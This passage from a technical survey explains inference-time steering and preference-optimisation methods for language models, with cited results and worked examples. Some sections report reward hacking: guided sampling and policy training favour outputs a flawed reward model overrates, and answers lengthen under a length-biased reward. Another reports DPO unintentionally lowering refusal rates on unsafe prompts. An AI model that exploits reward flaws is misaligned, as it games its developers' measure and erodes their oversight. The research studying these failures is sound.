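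Steering is efficient because small changes to each token's probability multiply over the length of a text, but this also makes it risky. In the letter example, steering makes each token at most 1.5 times as likely, but over 32 tokens it makes each good text about 430,000 times as likely. A faulty value function can multiply the probability of a bad text in the same way, and no limit like the factor-of-N bound prevents this.

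When a step is a whole sentence, the sampler cannot list every candidate. It can instead draw a sentence from the base model, keep it with a probability proportional to its value, and otherwise draw again. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can take up to exp(2B) draws per step, where B is the largest possible size of r/β. The paper's method learns from data how high values tend to go after each state and uses this to set the acceptance probabilities. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it matched best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer calls to the model.

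Practical systems often cap the number of retries. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a model writes a reasoning step, and the same model with a small add-on scores it. The sampler keeps the step if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise tries again from the same prefix. If every permitted attempt fails, it keeps the one with the highest score. There is also a limit on rejections across the whole answer, after which the sampler keeps every step. Because a step that fails the threshold can still end up in the answer, this kind of rejection only steers generation, and the scorer can't also serve as the acceptance check.

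### Scoring unfinished text

Using an ordinary reward model to score the prefix is unreliable because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete texts, so training does not determine the scores of partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, cite earlier work showing that such scores can be arbitrary. They also find faults in two common remedies.

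One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes, assuming that if one answer beat another, its prefix also beats the other's. A prefix's score then depends on which continuations are in the data. Suppose three answers share a prefix, and the best answer wins its comparison while two poor ones lose theirs. The model learns that the prefix wins only a third of the time, even though it leads to the best answer.

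The other remedy, controlled decoding, has the base model finish each prefix several times and trains a value function to predict the average reward. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the sampler favours the second prefix, which cannot reach the best answer. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible completion, which gives 6 and 4.

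Whether the average gives the wrong order depends on β. At β = 1, the correct values for the tilted distribution are 202 for the risky prefix and 55 for the safe one, so the risky prefix should score higher. At β = 5, they are 1.8 and 2.2, so the safe prefix should score higher. Scoring a prefix by its best completion corresponds to using a very small β, where it no longer matters how unlikely that completion is under the base model.

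These scores also take time to compute. If the sampler considers k candidate tokens, a standard reward model runs k times for every token of the answer. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) reduces the work by storing the reward model's earlier calculations, so that each call processes only the new token. FaRMA, a method from Rashid and colleagues, needs one call per token because its reward model scores every token in the vocabulary at once. On the summarisation dataset TLDR, it took an average of 2.99 seconds per text, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier methods.

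In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a model that scores partial solutions is usually called a process reward model. Developers can train one by running the base model many times from the same partial solution. If 30 of 100 continuations reach the right answer, the training target for that partial solution is 0.3. The trained model's scores are estimates, since the training data are limited and the network may not fit them perfectly.

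Madhow and colleagues bound the damage from such errors. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance between the steered and the tilted distribution is at most

½ · exp(2B) · √(sum over all steps of the mean squared error in log V).

The factor in front is 3.7 when B = 1 and about 200 when B = 3. Going by this guarantee alone, the same reward model may therefore be accurate enough for weak steering but too inaccurate for strong steering.

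### How small errors grow

Rohatgi and colleagues use the three-letter model to show how errors build up. Suppose the value function is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in "a" by 10%. The steered sampler then writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 10,000 letters, it writes "a" about 5,240 times, while the correct sampler would write it about 5,000 times, give or take 50. Almost every steered text therefore has more a's than the correct sampler would normally write. In general, the total variation distance grows in proportion to the size of the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

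An error in the value function can also cancel the steering. In another example, the base model writes 0s and 1s at random and the reward is the share of 1s. At the chosen β, the tilted distribution has 73% 1s. Suppose the value function is exact except that it scores each prefix without its last token. Its value is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But every candidate for the next token gets the same value, so the sampler writes 1 half the time, as the base model does.

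The late value function still contains useful information, because it reveals one step afterwards whether the last token was good. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, uses this information by sometimes deleting a token. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between these moves:

- add a token, with weight equal to the token's base probability times the estimated value of the longer prefix;
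- delete the last token, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.

A complete text can only stay or lose its last token.

With these weights, errors in V at unfinished prefixes change how long the walk takes but not the proportions of the finished texts. Take a prefix s and the longer prefix sa. In the long run, the walk moves from s to sa as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(sa) · V(sa), where p(sa) is the probability that the base model's text begins with sa. A complete text x has only one neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(x) · V(x). V is exact for a complete text because the reward is available, so p(x) · V(x) is the weight of x in the tilted distribution.

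The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that the estimated value of every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For a text of H tokens, the walk then needs a number of steps proportional to H²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so the sampler may have to run it about H times, for a total on the order of H³ steps. The distribution of finished texts can be made as close to the tilted distribution as the user likes. For a text of 1,000 tokens, H³ is a billion steps, and a refinement that reduces the total to the order of H² still leaves a million.

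A second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average over texts from the tilted distribution, and it does not require the exact final reward. The step count rises to the order of H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that typical texts from the tilted distribution are not much rarer in VGB's output than in that distribution.

The experiments used small models. In one, a network trained on balanced brackets completed an opening of a kind rare in its training data. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with samplers that choose among up to 32 candidate blocks at a time, and no setting of those samplers beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths more closely than token-by-token steering did (an error of 70 against 92, with standard errors of 8 and 7), but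 the types of object and the share of distinct test cases were about the same. These gains mostly required extra computation. The implementation also stopped at the first complete text, a shortcut that the theorems don't cover and can bias the output.

### Steering many partial answers at once

Sequential Monte Carlo works here too, with partial answers as the particles. A particle's weight at each step is its new estimated value divided by the old one. Unlike VGB, this method can extend all the partial answers in parallel.

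Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that N particles give an output within a total variation distance of

H · √( C · (1 + D) / N )

of the target. The target here is the base model reweighted by the final reward, and H is the number of steps. C is the largest factor by which the target makes any next step likelier than the base model does. D is a bound on the chi-squared divergence, at every length, between the correct distribution of partial answers and the one that the process reward model implies. It averages over partial answers, so the reward model may be badly wrong about a few of them if they are rare enough.

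The guarantee requires far more particles than is practical. With 100 steps, C = 2 and a perfect process reward model, it takes two million particles to bring the bound down to 0.1. A loose proof may explain part of this number, but not all of it. Golowich and colleagues show that even with a perfect process reward model, sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, whereas token-by-token steering would be exact with one. Resampling causes the problem because it makes the survival of one partial answer depend on the others. A variant that accepts or rejects each extension separately avoids this and needs only one particle when the values are exact.

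If the process reward model is wrong by a constant factor, the number of particles needed must grow with the length of the answer. Golowich and colleagues prove this for every particle method that chooses its partial answers without looking ahead. They show that log H / (4 log log H) particles are not enough for very long answers, where H is the number of steps. This lower bound is weak because it is less than 2 even for a million steps. The particle counts they prove sufficient grow much faster, at least in proportion to H, and the true requirement between the two is an open question.

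*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) relates the accuracy and running time of steering to *Bellman error*. A correct value function equals its average one step later, and the Bellman error ε measures how far the estimate departs from this rule at the worst prefix. For an answer of T steps, plain token-by-token steering produces a distribution within a total variation distance of 2Tε of its target. In the worst case, any sampler that gets reasonably close to the target needs time that grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, that factor is about 2 when ε is 0.01, 575 when it is 0.1, and over 500 billion when it is 0.5. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the time that sequential Monte Carlo needs grows only polynomially with length. The paper has no experiments, and its guarantees require far more particles than anyone uses.

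This is consistent with VGB tolerating a constant error at every prefix, because the two papers measure error differently. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the estimate with the true value, while Zhu and Lu compare it with itself one step later. A constant mismatch of ε at each step can compound over T steps to a total error factor of (1 + ε)^T, which the VGB theorem does not allow. If ε is 1/T, the total stays below e, about 2.7, and sampling should succeed under both theories. A process reward model therefore needs to be more consistent from step to step as answers get longer.

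Golowich and colleagues tested their theory on a task where they could compute the true values. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target was the same model with a different prompt. In one experiment they varied the accuracy of the process reward model across 50 cases, with 32 particles and 64 tokens. In another they kept the values exact and varied how far the target was from the base model. As the theory predicted, sampling error was higher when the process reward model was less accurate and when the target was further from the base model.

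The results on mathematics were good but did not fit the theory. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them, with N = 32 and 100 runs per problem. The sampler returned the particle with the highest final score. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in the Math500 benchmark, and results were similar on problems from the AIME competition. But when Golowich and colleagues adjusted the process reward model on ten problems, versions that diverged more from the correct values often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. Losing correct ones would hurt a sampler meant to reproduce the whole target distribution, but a mathematics problem needs only one correct solution.

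### Using a small aligned model as the guide

A developer may have a large base model and a much smaller model that someone has already aligned, meaning fine-tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. The small model can then take the place of a reward model. Let p be the large base model's next-token distribution, q the small base model's, and q* the small aligned model's. The *implicit reward* method draws each token v with probability proportional to

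p(v) · q*(v) / q(v).

If alignment tripled the small model's probability for a token, the method triples that token's weight in the large model.

This is value-guided decoding with a value function taken from the small model. Suppose the aligned small model q* is the tilted version of the small model q for some reward. The ratio q*(v)/q(v) is then the value of the prefix with v added, divided by the value of the prefix without it. Both values are averages over the small model's continuations, but the large model may continue the same prefix differently, for example by completing a proof that the small model would get wrong. The ratio is therefore an approximation for the large model even when the small model's alignment is perfect.

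*GenARM* (2024) lies between the two approaches. Its reward model is itself a next-token distribution, so one run gives a reward for every possible next token, and the rewards of the tokens in a text add up to its score. Value functions defined implicitly, through next-token probabilities, have another advantage. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if an estimated value function is exactly right for some other reward, its errors do not grow with the length of the text in token-by-token steering. They suggest this explains why implicit value functions have often worked better than ones trained by regression.

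Other methods let the small model write some of the tokens. The large model drafts a token, and a rule decides whether to keep it or to draw a replacement from q*. Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, compare three such rules:

- *Nudging* replaces the draft when the large model's most probable token has a probability below a threshold λ.
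- *Dual KAD* replaces it when the drafted token itself has a probability below λ.
- Their own rule, the *conservative confidence bet*, replaces it when its probability is more than a margin λ below that of the small model's most probable token.

Hammal and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because a low probability does not always mean that the large model is uncertain. It may assign a probability of 35% each to "like" and "such" because both are good ways to introduce an example.

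The implicit reward method can sometimes be rewritten as a replacement rule. If α is the overall chance of a replacement, the small model contributes α · q*(v) to the final probability of each token v, and the large model can add anything from zero to p(v). The rewriting works only if, for some α, every token's target probability lies between α · q*(v) and α · q*(v) + p(v). It can fail when the two models favour different tokens. Replacement rules have the practical advantage of not needing the small base model q.

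The table gives average accuracy in percent over three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of common-sense questions. It shows one threshold for each rule.

| Method | OLMo 2: 1B guides 13B | Qwen 3: 1.7B guides 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 34.1 | 74.1 |
| Small aligned model alone | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Implicit reward | 53.7 | 79.4 |
| Nudging, λ = 0.4 | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| Dual KAD, λ = 0.4 | 57.7 | 80.3 |
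| Confidence bet, λ = 0.2 | 58.9 | 80.5 |
| Large aligned model | 74.1 | 82.3 |

Every combination beats both of the models it combines, so the small model adds something the large one lacks, even where the two are about equally accurate alone. For OLMo 2, the best rule closes about 60% of the gap between the large base model and its aligned version. The better rules differ little, particularly for Qwen 3, where dual KAD with a threshold of 0.3 also reaches 80.5.

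## How does offline preference optimisation use a reward?

Offline preference optimisation uses the reward only to compare or score its training data, so the trained model needs no extra computation to generate an output. Guidance and best-of-N need both the reward and extra computation for every output. The most common training objective depends only on how two outputs compare, so training can succeed by that measure while the model produces the better output less often.

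### From the tilted distribution to a loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model towards the tilted distribution. It starts from that distribution's formula, solved for the reward:

r(x) = β log( p*(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z.

The obstacle is Z, a sum over every possible answer to a prompt. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards. If w is the preferred output and l the rejected one, a judge prefers w with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and the subtraction removes it:

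P(w over l) = σ( β log( p*(w)/p(w) ) − β log( p*(l)/p(l) ) ).

Everything left is a probability of a given text, which a language model can compute by multiplying its token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, q, in place of p* and minimise

−log σ( β log( q(w)/p(w) ) − β log( q(l)/p(l) ) ).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(q(x)/p(x)), known as the *implicit reward*, as the score. In the four-output example with β = 1, tilting raises the probability of C from 15% to 32% and lowers that of B from 30% to 24%. Their implicit rewards are therefore 0.77 and −0.23, which differ by 1, as their original rewards do.

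Each training step pushes log q(w) up and log q(l) down. The size of the push is β · σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w), so pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order get the strongest push, and pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

This method reaches the tilted distribution only if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judgements, the network can represent p*, and the comparisons cover enough outputs to determine the differences in reward between all possible outputs. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a fixed dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

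### Where the comparisons come from

In the original method, the developer draws two outputs per prompt from the base model and a person picks the better one. The developer doesn't train a separate reward model. Developers often reuse public comparisons instead of collecting new ones, and the outputs in those may come from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred outputs and use the result as p, which makes the stored outputs more typical of p.

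Scores from a reward model or a measurement can also determine which output is preferred. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) prepare some of their DPO data by drawing six outputs per prompt, scoring them with the reward model ArmoRM, and pairing the best with the worst. For programming problems, the score is the share of tests a program passes. Each pair records only which output scored higher, so a pair of programs that pass 90% and 10% of the tests gets the same label as a pair that pass 51% and 50%.

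Automatic labels also change where the loss is smallest. If human judges prefer w to l 73% of the time, the average loss is smallest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, and it rises if the gap widens further. A fixed reward model picks w every time, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and β no longer limits how far the model moves from the base. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a variant that Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error around a fixed target. This loss is smallest when log(q(w)/p(w)) exceeds log(q(l)/p(l)) by 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1.

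Hu and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and a wide family of similar losses share another fault. If the base model already answers some prompts ideally and others badly, then under mild assumptions about the data, any such loss that improves the bad answers must also move the model away from the ideal ones. For example, suppose judges prefer one of two good answers 73% of the time, and the base model already writes the two in a 73:27 ratio. Tilting applies the preference a second time, so the split becomes 88:12 with β = 1, and the second answer all but disappears with β = 0.1. This isn't a fault if the developer only wants the favourite answer.

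### When the preferred output becomes less likely

With β = 0.1, the loss before training is −log σ(0), or 0.69, because q equals p and both implicit rewards are zero. If training lowers the preferred output's log-probability by 2 and the rejected output's by 12, the preferred output's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the rejected output's. Multiplying 10 by β gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The loss would be the same if the preferred output's log-probability had risen by 2 and the rejected output's had fallen by 8.

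The loss has more than halved, but the preferred output has only about a seventh of its original probability. Since probabilities sum to 1, the rest has gone to outputs outside the pair. With some illustrative starting values:

| Output | Before | Change in log-probability | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | −2 | 0.054 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | −12 | 0.000002 |
| All others | 0.30 | +1.15 | 0.946 |

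*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to outputs about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected outputs also falls on test data.

Displacement can be severe even with one prompt and one-word answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained small language models to agree or disagree with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", but the lost probability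 went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless.

This happens because outputs share the network's parameters. Suppose a toy network places three answers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Their probabilities start at 10%, 80% and 10%, and training can only multiply each one by exp(h · position) and rescale. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to raise h, because "No" is higher on the scale. At h = 1, the odds of "No" against "Never" have grown by a factor of 2.7, as intended, but "No" has fallen from 80% to 51% and "Yes" has risen from 10% to 47%.

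Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove a similar result for real networks, which represent words by long vectors, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the internal states freely. With a single one-word comparison, the other words that gain the most probability are those whose vectors best match the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. For longer outputs, they derive a similarity score called CHES, which adds up the network's internal states along each output, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred output's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The probability of the preferred outputs fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the fall.

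According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises an output's likelihood when its true chance of winning its comparisons exceeds the chance that the current model implies. The likelihood of an output that usually wins can therefore fall if the model already overrates it. This condition alone would predict a rise for "No" in the one-prompt experiment, where it wins every comparison, so the overlap inside the network also matters.

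In an experiment on safety training, displacement made chat models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most of them. A judge model marked refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training aimed only to teach refusal.

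Adding an ordinary training term that directly raises the likelihood of preferred outputs kept refusal rates from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised them more, but this filter stopped working when Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs. They note that DPO has often improved general chat and instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in those settings.

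### Preference training for denoising models

DPO needs the probability of a finished output, and a diffusion model does not readily provide one. Many denoising paths can lead to the same image, and its exact probability sums over all of them. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum by comparing prediction errors. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, set out the procedure:

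1. Take a preferred image and a rejected one, and pick a random noise level.
2. Add known noise to both images.
3. Have the network in training and the base network each predict the noise.
4. For each image, subtract the base network's squared error from the trained network's, which gives d_w for the preferred image and d_l for the rejected one.

The loss is −log σ( −β(d_w − d_l) ), apart from constants. A negative d_w means the trained network denoises the preferred image better than the base network does, which stands in for a higher probability. Only the difference between d_w and d_l matters, so the loss can fall even while the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it worsens more on the rejected one.

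This loss uses information only from finished images. Kim, Lyu and colleagues propose a variant, DDSPO, with a separate target for each denoising step. For the preferred image, training moves the model toward the base network's prediction given the full prompt. For the rejected image, it moves the model away from the base network's prediction given a degraded prompt. DDSPO needs no human comparisons or reward model, and the paper reports that it matches or outperforms methods that use them. What the model learns depends on how the developer degrades the prompt.

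*Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SDPO for models that fill in masked tokens. SDPO hides part of a stored output and trains the network's prediction of the hidden tokens. The network predicts each position separately, so the probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities. Each step has its own target, a tilted distribution that reweights the base network's predictions by the reward of the finished output.

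SDPO also uses the size of the reward. For each prompt, it takes N stored outputs and assigns each a share proportional to exp(reward), so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become shares of 9%, 24% and 67%. It then computes a second set of shares from the implicit rewards and trains the network to bring them closer to the first set. With two outputs and reward shares of 100% and 0%, the loss reduces to a pairwise one like DPO's.

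Han and colleagues prove that solving all the steps also solves the problem for the whole denoising path, but for a particular path reward that sums one term per step. Each term is the logarithm of a ratio much like h(y)/h(x) in guided denoising. In guided denoising, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the final reward, but in SDPO they might not cancel, because β changes from step to step and the network's successive predictions may be inconsistent. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that finished outputs follow the tilted distribution for the original reward.

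The main experiments were on DNA sequences that switch on genes in liver cells and protein sequences meant to fold stably into a given shape. D2-DPO and VRPO are earlier adaptations of DPO to discrete diffusion.

| Method | DNA activity | DNA accessible to the cell | Protein stability | Proteins stable and correctly folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.54 | 34.4% |
| D2-DPO | 2.97 | 35.6% | 0.50 | 61.0% |
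| VRPO | 4.60 | 15.8% | 0.55 | 56.6% |
| SDPO | 6.30 | 94.8% | 1.40 | 75.5% |

These figures are model predictions, not laboratory results. The activity and stability predictors used for evaluation were fitted to a different part of the data than the reward models used for training, which reduces the risk of circularity but doesn't remove it. On DNA activity, SDPO also beat two reinforcement learning methods, DRAKES by 12% and diffu-GRPO by 7.5%.

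Much of the gain comes from using more than two outputs per prompt. In a separate protein test that used only the original stored outputs, average predicted stability was 0.53 with N = 2, 0.92 with N = 10, 1.12 with N = 25 and 1.06 with N = 100. Han and colleagues also tried generating and scoring new outputs from the latest model between rounds of training. This improved the DNA results further, but it meant the method was no longer strictly offline. New outputs probably also contributed to the protein score of 1.40 in the table, since the best score with only stored outputs was 1.12.

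SDPO also helped with ordinary text. Han and colleagues used it to train LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, on a public set of comparisons. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78.6 to 81.2, while training with D2-DPO instead gave 78.1.

### Training on absolute scores

DPO uses pairs because they remove Z. If Z were known, one scored output would be enough, because the tilted distribution's formula would then say exactly how far its log-probability should move:

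log( p*(x)/p(x) ) = r(x)/β − log Z.

Ordinary regression towards that target would require estimating Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs. This is hard because a few rare, high-scoring outputs dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z has a simple formula. It replaces each score with its quantile u, the share of base-model outputs to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores vary continuously, the quantiles of base outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. Therefore

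Z = ∫ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1), with u running from 0 to 1.

At β = 0.1, log Z is 7.7, and the target change in log-probability is 10u − 7.7. The best output should become 10 times as likely, an output at the 77th percentile should keep the same probability, and a median output should become about one-fifteenth as likely. The loss is β² times the squared difference between this target and the actual change. A high-quantile output that loses probability, as in the worked DPO case, increases the loss, regardless of what happens to other outputs.

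The target also limits the increase in an output's probability to a factor of about 1/β, however high the output's original score. Best-of-N has a similar limit, and Matrenok and colleagues interpret the target as roughly best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. Unlike best-of-N, though, a trained network can exceed its limit.

To estimate the quantiles, QRPO generates between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt from the base model before training and scores them. Some of its best chat results used only one reference. The estimated quantile is then 1 if the stored output scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, so it retains little information about the absolute score. More references helped when the base model had written the stored outputs, but made little difference when a stronger model had written them.

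Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method they compared. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. In chat, they measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a fixed competitor's, adjusting for length. The Llama model scored 50.6% with QRPO and 47.7% with DPO on one dataset, and 49.8% and 39.4% on another. QRPO's lead over DPO was smaller for Mistral 7B, which scored 44.4% with QRPO and 42.1% with DPO on the first dataset, and 38.8% with both on the second. Without the length adjustment, Mistral scored higher with DPO on both datasets.

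A quantile still can't be used as a pass mark. It only ranks an output against the base model's other attempts at the same prompt, so the best of a hundred wrong answers can get a quantile of 1.

### Using the trained model as a reward model

After DPO, β log(q(x)/p(x)) scores any text, so a developer could use the trained model to rank new outputs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this implicit reward with an explicit one, computed by a small layer added to the language model. Both were trained from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss.

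Razin, Lin and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

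Razin, Lin and colleagues explain that an explicit reward is computed from the network's internal state after it reads the whole answer, and that answers with similar meanings tend to produce similar states. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of specific words. Words that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely. For one-word answers and fixed internal states, the researchers prove that an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words absent from training, while an explicit reward can generalise if the internal states separate good answers from bad.

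They then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a mathematics dataset and on UltraFeedback, a set of chat comparisons. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
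| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different source | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward is much worse when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. It does better when chat-trained models rank mathematics and code, a result the theory doesn't explain.

Razin, Lin and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly above the explicit reward's 98.0%,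 although the same model never generated a correct route. A model can therefore learn to recognise good answers without being able to write them.

### Lower probability is not a prohibition

Like other fine-tuning, DPO makes the rejected output rarer without removing it. In the worked case, it would still appear about twice in every million draws. An unacceptable output that appears in no comparison may not become rarer, and displacement can make it more common.

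A comparison also can't show that both outputs are unacceptable. In some of the pairs in the refusal experiment, both answers complied with an unsafe prompt. One still had to be labelled "preferred", and the loss fell as its probability rose relative to the other's. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained the models on these pairs alone, refusal rates dropped, as they did with the full dataset.

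## How does steering differ from training the policy directly on the reward?

In direct policy training, a model learns from its own scored outputs, so the training data change as the model does. Language models usually learn more from fresh outputs than from a fixed set, and most of that benefit remains when the outputs are a few updates old. But repeated training magnifies errors in the reward, because outputs that score too high in one round become more common in the next.

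### One round of training

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model being trained (the *policy*) generates several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's *advantage*. It then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one. The loss also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

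Suppose the policy starts as the base model in the four-output example and draws the group A, A, B, D. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Their average is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and 2. The update makes D more likely, although D is the unacceptable output that the reward model overrates. At first only 18.5% of groups of four contain D, but 75% do once D makes up 29% of outputs, which is its share of the tilted distribution.

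If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when a math problem is so easy that every answer is right, or so hard that every answer is wrong.

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt. It trains an extra network to predict the reward from each unfinished answer and uses those predictions to compute an advantage for each token. Both algorithms can make several updates on one batch. To keep those updates small, they measure how much each token's probability has changed since the batch was generated. Once the probability has moved past a set limit in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the loss.

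### The same target, different results

Direct policy training with a KL penalty maximises the objective J(q), whose best solution is the tilted distribution. Exact guidance and DPO have the same ideal target, but each method misses it in a different way. Guidance that estimates the value of an unfinished output from one endpoint overshoots. DPO can move probability to outputs that appear in none of its comparisons. Direct policy training learns only from outputs that the policy generates, so a good output that the policy never generates has no effect on the weights.

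The methods also differ in practical ways:

| | Guidance and best-of-N | Offline preference optimisation | Direct policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of scored outputs | Base model, at each request | Fixed set, collected before training | Current policy, throughout training |
| Weights | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |
| Search for weaknesses in the reward | Starts afresh with each output | Confined to the fixed set | Builds up over many updates |
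| Cost of each new output | Extra runs of the generator, the reward model or both | One run of the generator | One run of the generator |
| Replacing the reward | Immediate | New labels and new training | New training |
| Withdrawing the reward | Switch it off | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |

Guidance can exploit a flaw in the reward, as the guided images showed, but each new output starts from the same base model. Suppose one base output in a million has a defect that the reward model rates highly. By the factor-of-N bound, best-of-16 returns such an output at most 16 times in a million. A fixed set of 10,000 base outputs has a 1% chance of containing one. A policy that generates 500,000 outputs during training has a 39% chance of producing one even if its probability never changes, and training on each one makes the next more likely.

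Many flaws come in degrees, which makes them easier to find. If a reward model slightly favours long answers, every small increase in length raises the score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained chat models against a reward model with this bias. Answers generally grew longer during training when the outputs came from the model being trained or a recent copy of it.

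Changing the weights can also damage skills that the reward doesn't measure. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chat reward alone reduced its accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics rewards together raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone. A guided model would return to its original 47.4% when the developer switched the guidance off.

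Training is worthwhile when a developer needs many outputs for the same reward. The training run generates 500,000 outputs up front, and each new output then takes one generation. Best-of-16 needs no training run but takes 15 extra generations per output, so it uses more generations in total after about 33,000 outputs. This comparison leaves out the computation needed for scoring and for updating the weights, which can be large. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and eight for generation in most runs.

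### Offline against online training

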